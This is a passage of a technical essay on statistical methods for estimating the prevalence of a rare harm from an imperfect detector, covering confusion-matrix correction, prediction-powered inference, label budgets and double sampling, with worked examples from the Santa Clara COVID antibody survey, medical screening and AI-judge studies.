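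Cai and colleagues use a strict method that starts with a 99.9% interval for each of the three rates. They lay a fine grid over the combinations of rates within those intervals and simulate new data at each grid point. They keep a prevalence if the test passes at the point where the observed data are least surprising. This takes about half a minute on a desktop computer.

*Confidence Intervals for Seroprevalence* (DiCiccio, Romano and colleagues, 2021) compared these approaches on simulated antibody surveys. The simulations used estimates from the first version of the Santa Clara survey as the true rates. With 401 known negatives and an f of 0.5%, a typical validation sample contained two false positives.

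| Method | Coverage of nominal 95% interval | Average length relative to the delta method |
|---|---|---|
| Delta method | 90.4% | 1.00 |
| Bootstrap | 89.5% | 1.01 |
| Test inversion, approximate, simulated | 94.6% to 96.5% | 0.98 to 1.02 |
| Test inversion, strict | 99.8% to 99.9% | 1.40 to 1.53 |
| Exact intervals for each rate, combined | 100.0% | 1.46 |

The ranges cover different test statistics and settings. Approximate test inversion corrects the coverage with almost no increase in interval length, because it shifts the interval instead of just widening it. The strict version guarantees coverage, but its intervals are at least 40% longer. DiCiccio and colleagues get the best overall results from an approximate version based on the likelihood ratio, which compares how well different prevalences fit the data.

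Cai and colleagues varied the false-positive rate, f, in similar simulations with a true prevalence of 1.2%. With 371 known negatives, coverage fell to 88.6% for the delta method and 89.8% for the bootstrap when f was 0.4%. Their exact method stayed at 95% or above. With 3,324 known negatives, the delta method and the bootstrap both stayed between 93% and 97% at every f they tried. At an f of 0.4%, the larger sample contains about 13 false positives on average and the smaller one about 1.5. The choice of method matters most when reviewers have found only a few false positives, and the estimate is then imprecise with any method.

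Weighting can make the bootstrap much worse. Cai and colleagues also simulated surveys that weight some people more than others to match the makeup of the population. With individual weights, the bootstrap interval contained the true value only 70.5% of the time when f was 0.4%, and only 49.9% of the time when specificity was perfect. Intervals from their own partly simulated method contained it 96.0% and 86.0% of the time, respectively. A company that samples some kinds of conversation more heavily and then reweights them could have the same problem.

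When nearly all the variance comes from f̂, as in the running example, applying the correction to the two ends of the exact interval for f is enough to get an interval for the prevalence. Five false positives in 5,000 negatives then give a prevalence interval from zero to 0.175%.

### The Santa Clara survey

The 2020 antibody survey had most of these problems. *COVID-19 Antibody Seroprevalence in Santa Clara County, California* (Bendavid, Mulaney and colleagues, 2020) describes recruiting the volunteers through Facebook advertisements and testing their blood on April 3 and 4. Reweighting the sample to match the county by zip code, sex and race raised the share of positive tests from 1.5% (50 of 3,330) to 2.8%.

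To correct for test errors, Bendavid and colleagues used 371 known negatives from the manufacturer, with two reported false positives, and another 30 tested at Stanford, with none. (The manufacturer's actual count was three, which Cai and colleagues use.) Combining the two sets gave a false-positive rate f of 0.5% and a corrected prevalence of 2.75%, with a published interval of 2.0% to 3.5%. Across three versions of the correction, Bendavid and colleagues estimated that between 48,000 and 81,000 people in the county had been infected, 50 to 85 times the number of confirmed cases.

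That interval was too narrow even by the delta method, which they said they had used. The variance formula gives an uncertainty of ±0.8 percentage points from the two false positives in 401 negatives alone, but the published margin for all three sources of error together was ±0.74.

Another version of their correction used only the 30 Stanford negatives. None tested positive, so f̂ and its estimated variance were both zero, and the published interval was 2.6% to 5.7%. Yet in the same article, the interval for the test's specificity based on those 30 samples goes down to 90.5%. At that specificity, false positives alone would have produced far more than 50 positive tests. They do warn that a specificity below 97.9% would bring the main estimate under 1% and its lower limit to zero.

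DiCiccio and colleagues reanalysed the first version without the demographic weights. The corrected prevalence was 1.2%, with a delta-method interval of 0.3% to 2.2%. Every interval they built by test inversion included zero. Most had an upper limit of about 2%, and the strict ones had upper limits of 2.6% to 2.8%. They conclude that the data could not rule out a very low prevalence.

At the end of April, Bendavid and colleagues released a revised version with far more validation data. It used 13 sets of known negatives with 3,324 samples in all, of which 16 tested positive. The estimate of f was still 0.5%, but much more precise. Under the variance formula with the unweighted figures, f̂ accounts for about 72% of the variance in the first version and 23% in the second. Most of the remaining uncertainty came from the survey, which had only 3,330 participants. A detector that scans millions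 of items would not have this sample-size limit.

The revised interval for the unweighted prevalence was 0.7% to 1.8%, which excludes zero. Cai and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the survey, got almost the same result with their exact method, 0.68% to 1.87%. Using the first preprint's 371 manufacturer samples, they had got zero to 2.06%. Adding more known negatives was enough to rule out zero without testing new volunteers.

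The weighted results were still less certain. The revised estimate was again 2.8%, but its published interval was now 1.3% to 4.7%. For the same data, Cai and colleagues' bootstrap gave an interval of 2.1% to 3.7%, and their more robust method gave 1.4% to 5.3%.

The larger validation set pooled 13 sets from different places and times, which assumes that the test had the same false-positive rate in each. Andrew Gelman and Bob Carpenter reanalysed the survey with a Bayesian model that allowed the rate to differ between sets. They put the prevalence between 0% and 2.1%, according to *Predictive values, uncertainty, and interpretation of serology tests for the novel coronavirus*. Their interval for specificity was 98.8% to 99.8%, about twice as wide as the 99.2% to 99.7% that Bendavid and colleagues got by pooling. If the rate varies between sets, 3,324 negatives from 13 sets carry less information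 than the same number drawn at random from the surveyed population.

### Do general error bounds help?

Machine-learning researchers have studied the same problem for any number of classes, and their theorems might seem to offer a ready-made sample size. Lipton and colleagues prove an error bound for BBSE. It concerns the weights w, one per class, which are the ratios of each class's share in the new data to its share in the validation set. With n labeled items, m scanned items and k classes, the bound is

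**‖ŵ − w‖² ≤ (c / σ²) · (‖w‖² log n / n + k log m / m)**

where c is a constant and σ is the smallest singular value of the confusion matrix. This is the least that the matrix can stretch any vector of length one. Inverting the matrix can magnify an error by up to 1/σ, so a small σ means an unstable estimate. If the detector cannot tell two classes apart, σ is zero and the bound is infinite.

The matrix in the theorem records how often each combination of true class and detector output occurs in the validation set, so σ also depends on the mix of labels. For a perfect detector, σ equals the share of the rarest class. For the detector in the running example, σ is 0.44 if half of the validation set is harmful, 0.035 if the set has 5,000 negatives and 200 positives, and 0.0009 if reviewers label a random sample of the population.

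The theorem applies only when n exceeds 80 log(n)/σ². That takes about 3,400 labels for the balanced set, 920,000 for the set with 5,000 negatives per 200 positives, and two billion for the random sample. But the variance formula gives a useful answer with just 5,000 negatives and 200 positives, far fewer labels than the theorem requires.

The bound also doesn't show that a small f reduces the number of labels needed. According to the sample-size formula, cutting f from 1% to 0.01% reduces the required negatives a hundredfold. In the bound, f matters only through σ, which rises from 0.438 to 0.440 for a balanced validation set, so the bound improves by only about 1%.

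The reason is that the proof bounds the random variation from each labeled item by the same constant for every detector, so it leaves out the factor f(1 − f), which reduces the number of labels needed when false positives are rare. With the constants in the proof, a balanced validation set would need more than 100 billion labels to guarantee an error below 0.02 percentage points, even with unlimited scanning. The guarantee holds with near certainty instead of 95% confidence, but that explains little of the gap. The theorem shows that the method converges and that its error depends on how well the detector separates the classes, but it was never meant for planning a labeling budget.

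Azizzadenesheli, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Regularized Learning for Domain Adaptation under Label Shifts*, address the small samples that Lipton and colleagues' theorem excludes. They point out that an estimated confusion matrix can come arbitrarily close to having no inverse, in which case BBSE's answer can be arbitrarily bad. Their method, RLLS, estimates the shift θ = w − 1 by minimizing

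**‖Ĉθ − b̂‖ + Δ‖θ‖**

Here Ĉ is the estimated confusion matrix, and b̂ is the difference between the detector's output rates in the new data and in the validation set. Δ is an upper limit on the error in Ĉ. The second term penalizes large shifts, so the estimate moves closer to no shift when the data are noisy. The method's error bound requires no minimum sample size and improves on the earlier bound by a factor of k. In experiments on image data with large shifts and many unlabeled items, its weight estimates had about a tenth of the error of earlier methods.

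For a rare harm, though, the penalty either has no effect or moves the estimate in the wrong direction. Moving a given distance from the exact solution raises the first term by at least σ times that distance, where σ is computed from Ĉ, and lowers the penalty by at most Δ times that distance. So if Δ is smaller than σ, the best solution is the ordinary correction. If Δ is larger, RLLS can pull the estimate toward the share of harmful items in the validation set, which is 3.8% for 5,000 negatives and 200 positives and 50% for a balanced set. Neither is a sensible default for a harm that affects one item in a thousand. The RLLS bound also divides by σ and has no term for f(1 − f), so it doesn't reflect the benefit of a small f either.

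### One estimate of f for many weeks

A company that tracks a harm over time will usually estimate f once and use it every week. Edwards and colleagues describe the equivalent for comparing two groups: if the test's error rates are the same in both, one pair of estimates can serve for both. The shared error then largely disappears from the comparison. For weeks 1 and 2,

**π̂₂ − π̂₁ = (q̂₂ − q̂₁) / (r̂ − f̂)**

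In the difference between the two weeks' prevalence estimates, f̂ cancels from the numerator but remains in the divisor, where an error of 0.05 percentage points changes the result by less than 0.1%. The ratio of the two estimates is (q̂₂ − f̂) / (q̂₁ − f̂), in which f̂ does not cancel.

Suppose the true prevalence rises from 0.10% to 0.12%, which raises the flag rate from 0.190% to 0.208%. The next table shows what the company would calculate with three values of f̂.

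| f̂ | Week 1 | Week 2 | Difference | Relative rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 0.156% | 0.176% | 0.020 points | 13% |
| 0.10% (correct) | 0.100% | 0.120% | 0.020 points | 20% |
| 0.15% | 0.044% | 0.064% | 0.020 points | 45% |

An error in f̂ shifts both weeks' prevalence estimates by the same amount, so it doesn't affect the difference between them. With a million items scanned each week, the 95% interval for the difference is 0.020 ± 0.014 percentage points, so the company can be fairly confident that the harm increased. But with the same 5,000 labeled negatives, the estimate for either week is uncertain by ±0.098 points. To reduce f̂'s contribution to that uncertainty to ±0.014 points, reviewers would have to label about 250,000 negatives.

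A claim that the harm rose by 20% also depends on the prevalence level, because that level is the denominator. Errors in f̂ do not affect the direction of the change or a finding of no change, but they can affect everything else.

Estimating f afresh each week from a new set of 5,000 negatives would make the errors in f̂ independent between weeks, widening the interval for the difference to about ±0.14 points, ten times as wide as before. If reviewers do label 5,000 negatives every week, it is better to pool them and recalculate every past week with the same f̂. After a year, the 260,000 pooled labels would also estimate the prevalence level to within about 0.014 points, apart from the small errors in q̂ and r̂. Averaging a year of weekly estimates that all use the original f̂ would shrink the errors in q̂ but not the error in f̂, which would be the same every week.

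Charts should show the two kinds of uncertainty separately. If every week has an error bar of ±0.098 points, a rise of 0.02 points looks like noise. Narrow bars on each week, with a separate note that the whole line could be about 0.1 points higher or lower, would be more accurate.

The cancellation requires the true f to stay the same from week to week. If f rose from 0.1% to 0.118%, perhaps because users began writing about a violent new film, the flag rate would rise just as much as in the example and the company would report the same 0.02-point increase in harm.

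## How should a fixed number of labels be spent, and when is direct labeling better?

A validation set needs both harmful and harmless items, so a company with a fixed labeling budget has to decide how many labels go to each class. With n₀ negatives and n₁ positives, the terms of the variance formula that depend on this choice are

(1 − π)² f(1 − f) / n₀ + π² r(1 − r) / n₁

At the best split, moving one label from either class to the other would gain nothing. Adding a negative reduces the first term by about (1 − π)² f(1 − f)/n₀², and adding a positive reduces the second by about π² r(1 − r)/n₁². Setting these equal and taking square roots gives

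**n₀/n₁ = ((1 − π)/π) · √( f(1 − f) / (r(1 − r)) )**

In the running example, the first factor is 999 and the second is 0.105. Their product is about 105, so the best split has about 105 negatives for each positive. The first factor is large because harmless items make up nearly the whole population, and the second is small because estimates of a rate near 0.1% vary much less from sample to sample than estimates of a rate near 90%.

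The next table shows how many labels different splits need to estimate prevalence to within 20%, assuming the detector has scanned enough items to make the flag rate q exact.

| Negatives per positive | Negatives | Positives | Total labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 118,000 | 118,000 | 237,000 |
| 10 | 119,000 | 11,900 | 130,000 |
| 105 (best) | 120,000 | 1,100 | 121,000 |
| 999 (random sample) | 129,000 | 129 | 129,000 |

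Splitting the labels evenly between positives and negatives nearly doubles the number needed, but any ratio between 10 and 1,000 negatives per positive comes within 8% of the minimum. Finding the 1,100 positives in the third row by random sampling would take more than a million labels. If positives cost more than negatives, the best ratio is multiplied by the square root of their relative cost. If a positive costs 100 times as much as a negative, the best ratio is about 1,050 to 1, close to the ratio in a random sample of the population.

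### Choosing the split from a pilot

The formula needs f, r and π, which the company is trying to measure. Lee and colleagues start with a small pilot, for example ten labeled items of each class. They estimate both error rates from it, after adding one imaginary right verdict and one wrong one to each class, as the Lang–Reiczigel interval does. Then they divide the full budget by a simplified rule, which in the notation used here is

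n₀/n₁ ≈ ((1 − q)/q) · √( f / (1 − r) )

They tested the rule on a simulated judge with f = 30% and r = 90%, using 1,000 scanned items and 200 labels. Over 10,000 repetitions at each of 21 true scores, it produced shorter intervals than an even split of the labels. It also shortened intervals at other error rates and with 500 labels.

The rule uses the flag rate where the exact formula uses the prevalence. This is reasonable when both error rates are small compared with the prevalence, but for a rare harm the flag rate can be much higher than the prevalence. In the running example, about half the flags are false, so the rule gives a ratio of 53 to 1 instead of 105 to 1. Using the rule's ratio raises the number of labels needed by only about 0.5%.

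The substitution matters more when the detector is poor. In Lee and colleagues' simulated setting with a true score of 10%, the judge accepts 36% of answers. Their rule then gives a split of about 3 to 1, while the variance formula gives about 14 to 1. By the variance formula, their rule makes the interval 16% shorter than an even split would, and the best split would make it 21% shorter.

A ten-item pilot also gives almost no information about a false-positive rate of 0.1%. It would find no false positives 99% of the time, and adding the imaginary false positive would then put the estimate of f at 8%. If the detector flagged nine of the ten positives, the rule would give a split of 372 to 1. Even that error adds less than 2% to the number of labels needed, because that number changes little near the best split. The pilot is good enough for choosing the split, but the total number of labels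 still depends on f.

### Scanning more items or validating the detector

Epidemiologists face a wider version of this choice, because each test kit used on a known sample in the laboratory leaves one fewer for the survey. Larremore, Fosdick and colleagues (2022) studied this trade-off in *Optimizing prevalence estimates for a novel pathogen*, using a Bayesian model to analyse the survey and validation data together. In one example, 75 of 500 people surveyed test positive. With 100 validation tests, the 95% interval for prevalence is 5.4% to 18.2%. Using 200 validation tests, with the same observed error rates and no new survey participants, narrows it to 8.4% to 18.0%.

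With 1,000 tests and an expected prevalence of 15%, recall of 93% and specificity of 98%, the interval was narrowest when about a third of the tests went to validation, with at least twice as many for known negatives as for known positives. The variance formula gives nearly the same split: 698 tests for the survey, 229 for known negatives and 74 for known positives.

These proportions assume that every test costs the same. In the running example, if a scan cost as much as a human label, 58% of the budget should go to scanning. Larremore and colleagues mention unequal costs as a possible extension. The standard solution is to make each sample's size proportional to its contribution to the standard error, divided by the square root of its unit cost.

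Suppose a human label costs 1,000 times as much as a scan. The company should then scan about 44 items for each labeled negative, and about 96% of the money would go to labels. Reaching the 20% target would require about 124,000 labeled negatives and 5.4 million scans. The company should still run plenty of scans, because with only one million, error in the flag rate would account for about 23% of the permitted variance, compared with 2% with ten million.

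The joint model also lets survey results correct the estimated error rates. In another of Larremore and colleagues' examples, 95 of 100 known negatives test negative, which suggests a specificity of 95%. But only 10 of 1,000 people in the survey test positive, when a 5% false-positive rate would produce about 50 even if nobody had the disease. The model raises its most likely specificity to 97.7%. The simple correction would give a negative prevalence because it takes the false-positive rate from the validation set alone.

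### Skipping the correction

Reviewers could instead label a random sample of the population and report the share that is harmful. This needs no detector. The variance is π(1 − π)/n, so the number of labels for a relative margin ε is

z²(1 − π) / (ε²π)

For a prevalence of 0.1% and a 20% margin, direct labeling takes about 96,000 labels, fewer than any split in the table above requires. If the company validates the detector on a random sample, it needs 129,000 labels. It could estimate prevalence more precisely from those same labels by counting the harmful items and ignoring the detector.

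The correction does worse because it uses the labels only to estimate f and r, and its only other input is the flag rate. It leaves out the share of harmful items in the random sample, which is itself an estimate of prevalence.

With very few labels, even the raw flag rate can be closer to the truth than the corrected estimate. In the running example, the raw rate is 0.09 percentage points too high, and the corrected estimate's standard error is larger than that until the random validation set has roughly 1,700 items. Lee and colleagues saw a similar effect when they used GPT-4.1 to rank six chatbots by how often people preferred their answers. With 10% of the human-labeled comparisons set aside for validation, the raw scores ranked all six correctly in 86% of random splits, and the corrected scores in only 46%. With 40% set aside, the corrected scores ranked all six correctly in 75% of splits,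 and the raw scores in 61%.

### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) uses both sources of information. It starts with the share of harmful items in a random labeled sample, then adjusts for how unusual that sample looks to the detector:

**estimated prevalence = share harmful in the sample + λ · (flag rate of the population − flag rate of the sample)**

If the sample happens to contain too many flagged items, it probably also contains too many harmful ones, so the adjustment lowers the estimate. The weight λ sets the size of the adjustment. Since the two flag rates are equal on average, the adjustment adds no bias for any fixed λ, however inaccurate the detector is.

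The original version of PPI sets λ to 1. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023) point out in *PPI++* that this can give wider intervals than the labels alone when predictions are inaccurate, so they choose λ from the data to minimise the variance. When the number of scanned items is very large, the best λ is the covariance of the label and the flag divided by the variance of the flag. Setting λ to 0 gives direct labeling, so in large samples the tuned version never does worse than labels alone.

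For a yes-or-no detector, the best λ is the share of flagged items that are harmful minus the share of unflagged items that are harmful. In the running example, λ is 47% minus 0.01%, or about 0.47. Suppose reviewers label 55,000 random items and find 63 harmful ones, or 0.115%. The detector flagged 120 items in this sample, or 0.218%, but only 0.190% of the population. The adjustment is 0.47 × (0.190% − 0.218%), or about −0.013 percentage points, which lowers the estimate to 0.101%.

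As a rule of thumb, PPI++ reduces the required number of labels by a fraction ρ², the squared correlation between the human label and the flag (*Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference*, 2026). For a rare harm, ρ² is roughly recall times precision, which here is 0.9 × 0.47, or 0.43. PPI++ would therefore need 55,000 labels, compared with 96,000 for direct labeling.

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, derive variance formulas for the correction and both versions of PPI. If D is the number of labels that direct labeling needs, then with unlimited scanning and a random labeled sample their formulas reduce to

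- PPI++: D · (1 − ρ²)
- confusion-matrix correction: D · (1 − ρ²) / ρ²

The following table applies the formulas to a prevalence of 0.1%, a recall of 90% and a 20% margin.

| False-positive rate | ρ² | Direct labeling | Correction | Original PPI | PPI++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.07 | 96,000 | 1.2 million | 960,000 | 89,000 |
| 0.1% | 0.43 | 96,000 | 129,000 | 105,000 | 55,000 |
| 0.01% | 0.81 | 96,000 | 23,000 | 19,000 | 18,000 |

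In the running example, the original PPI is worse than direct labeling because it counts each surplus flag as one harmful item, when fewer than half are harmful. The last row is too optimistic for all three methods that use the detector, because samples of that size would contain only about two false positives and two missed harms. Stratified designs, which label flagged items at a higher rate than the rest, lower all these figures.

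*Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves that no unbiased estimator using the same random labels and yes-or-no flags has a lower variance than PPI++. Using the detector's flags can therefore reduce the number of labels needed for a given precision by a factor of at most 1/(1 − ρ²), which is 1.74 here, no matter how many items the detector scans.

They also prove that the factor cannot exceed two when an AI judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates. The same limit applies to a rare harm if the population is treated as the "model" and the share of harmless items, here 99.9%, as its score. The detector is no more accurate than that score when its precision is 50% or lower, meaning at least half of its alarms are false. In that case, it can at most halve the number of random labels needed.

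A detector's high accuracy does not guarantee that using it will reduce the number of human labels needed. Dorner and colleagues show that a judge can agree with humans at any rate short of 100%, have no overall bias and still not reduce that number. For example, if reviewers find one item in a thousand harmful, a detector that flags one in a thousand at random would agree with them on 99.8% of items, but its flags would have no correlation with harm. On standard tests of language models, Dorner and colleagues found that a judge could cut the number of labels needed by less than half in nearly every case. The exception was when leading models judged a much weaker one.

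PPI++ is just as vulnerable to small counts as the correction. In the running example, 37% of random samples of 1,000 items contain no harmful item. In those samples, the estimated λ and the estimated prevalence are both zero, and the standard interval has zero width. *Pro-Active Inference* (2026) develops a related method that chooses which items to label. It reports severe undercoverage on a data set of rare events and describes such events as a challenge when labels are limited.

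### When the correction beats direct labeling

Lee and colleagues work out when a set of random labels is more useful for correcting the detector than for estimating prevalence directly. For large samples and unlimited scanning, their condition is

(1 − π) f(1 − f) + π r(1 − r) ≤ J² π(1 − π)

When the harm is rare and f is small, 1 − π and 1 − f are close to 1 and J is close to r. The condition becomes f + πr(1 − r) ≤ r²π, or

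**f ≤ r(2r − 1) · π**

With 90% recall, the correction beats direct labeling only if f is below about 0.72 times the prevalence. In the running example that limit is 0.072%, and the detector's actual rate is higher, at 0.1%. With 70% recall the limit falls to 0.28 times the prevalence, and with recall of 50% or less the correction never beats direct labeling. Even if the company knew recall exactly, the limit for a detector with 90% recall would rise only to 0.81 times the prevalence.

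The condition is equivalent to ρ² being above one half, which the company can check by multiplying recall by precision. Here the product is 0.43, so direct labeling is better. With 90% recall, precision would have to exceed about 56% to meet the condition.

Lee and colleagues compared seven AI judges, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 3 Flash, with human votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people choose the better of two chatbot answers. None of the judges was accurate enough for the correction to beat human labels alone, although Claude Opus 4.6 came close. On AlpacaEval, another benchmark of human preferences, GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough when it judged GPT-4's answers.

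Newer models may do better, and preferences are hard to predict because people often disagree about which answer is better. But we can infer little from these results about rare harms, where the requirement is far stricter. A judge that is equally accurate on both classes needs 85.4% accuracy to meet Lee and colleagues' condition if half of the items are positive, but about 99.9% if only 0.1% are.

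### Reusing the labels

The comparison so far covers a single estimate, but a company that measures the harm every month can reuse the same f and r as long as label shift holds. Direct labeling and PPI++ need a new random sample each month, because both start from the share of harmful items in that sample.

| Months measured | Direct labeling | PPI++ | Correction with reused rates |
|---|---|---|---|
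| 1 | 96,000 | 55,000 | 129,000 |
| 2 | 192,000 | 110,000 | 129,000 |
| 3 | 288,000 | 165,000 | 129,000 |
| 12 | 1.2 million | 660,000 | 129,000 |

By the second month, the correction has needed fewer labels than direct labeling, and by the third, fewer than PPI++. In general, it needs fewer than PPI++ once the number of months exceeds 1/ρ². With an f of 1%, that would take until the fourteenth month, by which time users' behaviour or the product may have changed enough to alter f. A new chatbot model could also change f immediately.

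The methods in the table give equally precise estimates for any one month, but PPI++ is more precise over longer periods. The errors in twelve monthly PPI++ estimates are independent, so the average for the year would be accurate to within about 6%. The twelve corrected estimates share the error in f, so their average would still be uncertain by about 20%.

Reusing error rates is better for measuring changes in prevalence. The difference between two monthly PPI++ estimates is uncertain by about 0.028 percentage points, enough to hide a rise from 0.10% to 0.12%. With reused rates and ten million scans a month, the uncertainty is about 0.004 points.

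### Efficiency and robustness

Chen and colleagues recommend PPI++. They prove that for yes-or-no labels, PPI++ with the best λ has the smallest variance any regular estimator can achieve in large samples. The original PPI has a larger variance, and the confusion-matrix correction has the largest. Lee and colleagues instead recommend the confusion-matrix correction because it stays unbiased under label shift.

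Chen and colleagues tested the methods on human votes between pairs of chatbots, with GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 as judges. For each of three pairs, they used a random 10% of the votes (41 to 49) as labels. The 90% intervals for the win rate from PPI++ were 0.27 to 0.30 wide on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. The correction's intervals were 0.76 to 0.96 wide, so they included most possible win rates.

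These judges were weak, with J between 0.14 and 0.46, and dividing by a small J greatly magnifies errors. The textbook formula for the human labels alone gives widths of about 0.24 to 0.26, so the judges seem to have barely narrowed even the PPI++ intervals. In the running example J is 0.899, and with equal numbers of random labels the correction's interval would be only about 1.5 times as wide as PPI++'s.

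Chen and colleagues assume that the labeled items are a random sample of the population being measured, and they leave label shift to future work. Lee and colleagues assume only that f and r stay the same.

Suppose prevalence doubles from 0.1% to 0.2% and the company keeps using its old labels. The flag rate rises from 0.190% to 0.280%, and the correction gives an estimated prevalence of 0.2%. The original PPI gives 0.19%. PPI++ with λ still at 0.47 gives only 0.143%, so it misses more than half of the increase. PPI++ needs fewer labels because it relies partly on the labeled sample's prevalence, which is now out of date.

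Fresh random labels protect against changes in the false-positive rate, f. If f rises, a correction that uses the old f counts the extra false alarms as harm. PPI++ with a new random sample remains unbiased because the sample and the population have the same new f.

*Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) shows this kind of protection in simulations of a related method. The intervals stayed valid when the AI judges were strongly biased, and when all of them failed in the same way on about 8% of items. Their validity comes from random human checks, and the judges' accuracy affects only how many checks are needed.

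PPI++ is the better choice for a single estimate in the running example. A company planning regular measurements can also start with PPI++ and keep the labels. After three months it would have 165,000 random labels, more than the 129,000 the correction requires. If f has stayed the same, the company can then switch to the correction without more labeling.

The monthly samples are only a rough check on whether f has changed. Each set of 55,000 labels contains about 55 false positives, so the difference in f between two months is uncertain by about 0.037 percentage points. An undetected change of that size would shift the corrected prevalence by about 0.04 points, or 40% of the true prevalence.

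## Can reviewers check only the items the detector flags?

In the running example, a sample of 118,000 random negatives contains only about 118 false positives. The other 117,900 or so labels confirm that items the detector didn't flag are harmless, and reviewers can skip nearly all of them. Counting the flags takes no human labeling, so reviewers only need to estimate what share of them is false, which they can do by labeling a random sample of flagged items.

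### From precision to the false-positive rate

Take a large unlabeled pool in which harm is rare. There are two ways to write the share of the pool that is both harmless and flagged. Harmless items make up 1 − π of the pool and the detector flags a share f of them, which gives f(1 − π). Flagged items make up q of the pool and, if P is the detector's precision, a share 1 − P of them is harmless, which gives q(1 − P). Setting the two equal gives

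**f = q(1 − P) / (1 − π)**

In the running example this is 0.1899% × 0.526 / 0.999, or 0.1%.

Now let reviewers label m flagged items, drawn at random. Their estimate of P has a standard error of √(P(1 − P)/m). If the pool is large enough to make q almost exact, then

**SE(f̂) ≈ q/(1 − π) · √(P(1 − P)/m)**

As before, 1.96 standard errors must not exceed the permitted error in f, επJ/(1 − π). Since qP = rπ and q(1 − P) = f(1 − π), solving for m gives

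**m ≈ z² r f(1 − π) / (J² ε² π)**

A 20% margin requires labels for 107 flagged items. If reviewers judge 56 of them harmless, the estimated false-positive rate f is 0.0995%, with a 95% interval from about 0.082% to 0.118%. The corrected prevalence then lies between about 0.081% and 0.121%. Reaching the same precision with random negatives would take 118,000 labels.

Checking only flagged items reduces the number of labels needed by a factor of about 1/(rπ), which is about 1,100 here and grows as harm becomes rarer. The next table repeats the earlier calculation for a 20% margin and 90% recall, assuming the pool has the same prevalence as the population being measured.

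| True prevalence | f = 1% | f = 0.1% | f = 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 108 | 11 | 1 |
| 0.1% | 1,090 | 107 | 11 |
| 0.01% | 10,900 | 1,070 | 107 |

When reviewers check only flagged items, a tenfold drop in prevalence multiplies the number of labels needed by ten instead of a hundred. In the bottom-left cell, the number falls from 120 million to 10,900. The smallest entries are too low, for the same reason as before. With f = 0.01% and a prevalence of 0.1%, 11 flagged items would contain about one false alarm, and an exact interval requires about 30 labels, compared with 32,000 under random sampling.

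The pool can come from a different population than the one being measured, and a pool with less harm requires fewer labels. If its prevalence of harm is 0.01% instead of 0.1%, the number of labels falls from 107 to about 11, because nearly every flag is then false and little uncertainty remains for reviewers to resolve. But the pool's harmless items must resemble those in the population of interest, or f will differ.

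### How large the pool must be

The pool is a sample too, so q has its own error. With N items in the pool, the squared relative standard error of f̂ is about

**P / ((1 − P)m) + 1/(qN)**

The second term is one over the number of flags in the pool. In the running example, the 20% target requires:

| Items in the pool | Items flagged | Flagged items to label |
|---|---|---|
| 119,000 | 226 | all 226 |
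| 200,000 | 380 | 155 |
| 500,000 | 950 | 122 |
| 1 million | 1,899 | 114 |
| 10 million | 18,990 | 108 |

The smallest workable pool is about as large as the random sample of negatives it replaces, but only the detector has to process every item. To keep the error in q below 5% of the permitted variance, the pool needs about 1.25 million items, of which about 2,400 would be flagged.

If a human label costs 1,000 times as much as a scan, the cheapest design is to scan about 144,000 items and label 188 flagged items, which costs about as much as 330 labels. Most companies will already have scanned far more than 144,000 items.

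The harmful items that the detector misses hardly affect the false-positive rate f, because they enter the formula only through the 1 − π in the divisor. If the pool's prevalence π could be anything from zero to 1%, f would lie between 0.0999% and 0.1009%, while the target allows an error of 0.018 percentage points either way. Reviewers can therefore skip the unflagged items and use a rough guess for π.

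### Double sampling and medical screening

Statisticians call the general design double sampling, or two-phase sampling. A cheap but fallible method classifies a large sample, and an expensive, accurate method classifies part of it. In 1970, Tenenbein worked out the theory for yes-or-no data, including the cheapest combination of the two sample sizes for a given precision. In his version, the second sample is drawn at random from the first, so it consists almost entirely of unflagged items when flags are rare. With a yes-or-no detector and large samples, the estimate is as precise as the one from PPI++. Drawing the second sample only from flagged items gives a far better estimate of f but no direct information about missed harms.

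*Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* explains that medical screening programmes usually give the definitive test to people whose screening test was positive, because it may be too invasive or expensive to give to everyone.

*Cutoff value determines the performance of a semi-quantitative immunochemical faecal occult blood test* (van Rossum, van Rijn and colleagues, 2009) describes a Dutch bowel-cancer programme of this kind. Of 6,157 people who returned a stool test, 526 tested positive at the lowest cutoff, and 428 of those had a colonoscopy. Doctors found cancer or an advanced growth in 189, so the other 239 were false alarms. The researchers say they cannot calculate sensitivity, but that when the disease is rare, specificity can be "quite reliably estimated" by ignoring missed cases.

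Their counts support that. If the 98 people who skipped the colonoscopy were like those who had one, the false-positive rate is about 5.0%, and it would still be only 5.2% if the test had missed as many lesions as it found. Those 98 people create more uncertainty, because the rate would be 4.1% if all of them had lesions and 5.6% if none did.

A much larger example comes from rapid COVID-19 tests in English schools and colleges. *Lateral flow device specificity in phase 4 (post-marketing) surveillance* (Wolf, Hulmes and Hopkins, 2021) reports 999,353 tests, of which 2,332 (0.23%) were positive. Of those positives, 1,948 had a follow-up PCR test, which is more accurate, and PCR confirmed 1,576. The formula gives an f of about 0.045%, give or take a tenth of that value. A study of random negatives would have needed PCR tests on more than 800,000 uninfected people to reach the same precision.

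The figure depends on the follow-up test being right. When Wolf and colleagues allowed for infections that PCR misses, their best fit for f was 0.03%. Human reviewers also make mistakes, and labeling more flagged items does not remove those mistakes.

### A limit on f that needs no labels

The false alarms cannot outnumber the flags, so f(1 − π) cannot exceed q. Therefore

**f ≤ q / (1 − π)**

With a detector that beats chance, the limit is simply q, which served earlier as a ceiling for planning a sample.

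The UK's Office for National Statistics (ONS) used this argument for the PCR test in its national COVID-19 survey, which swabbed people in randomly chosen households whether or not they had symptoms. According to ONS's *Coronavirus (COVID-19) Infection Survey*, 159 of 208,730 samples tested positive between 31 July and 10 September 2020. That is 0.08%, so specificity would have been above 99.9% even if every positive were false. Allowing for sampling error, the upper limit on f is about 0.09%.

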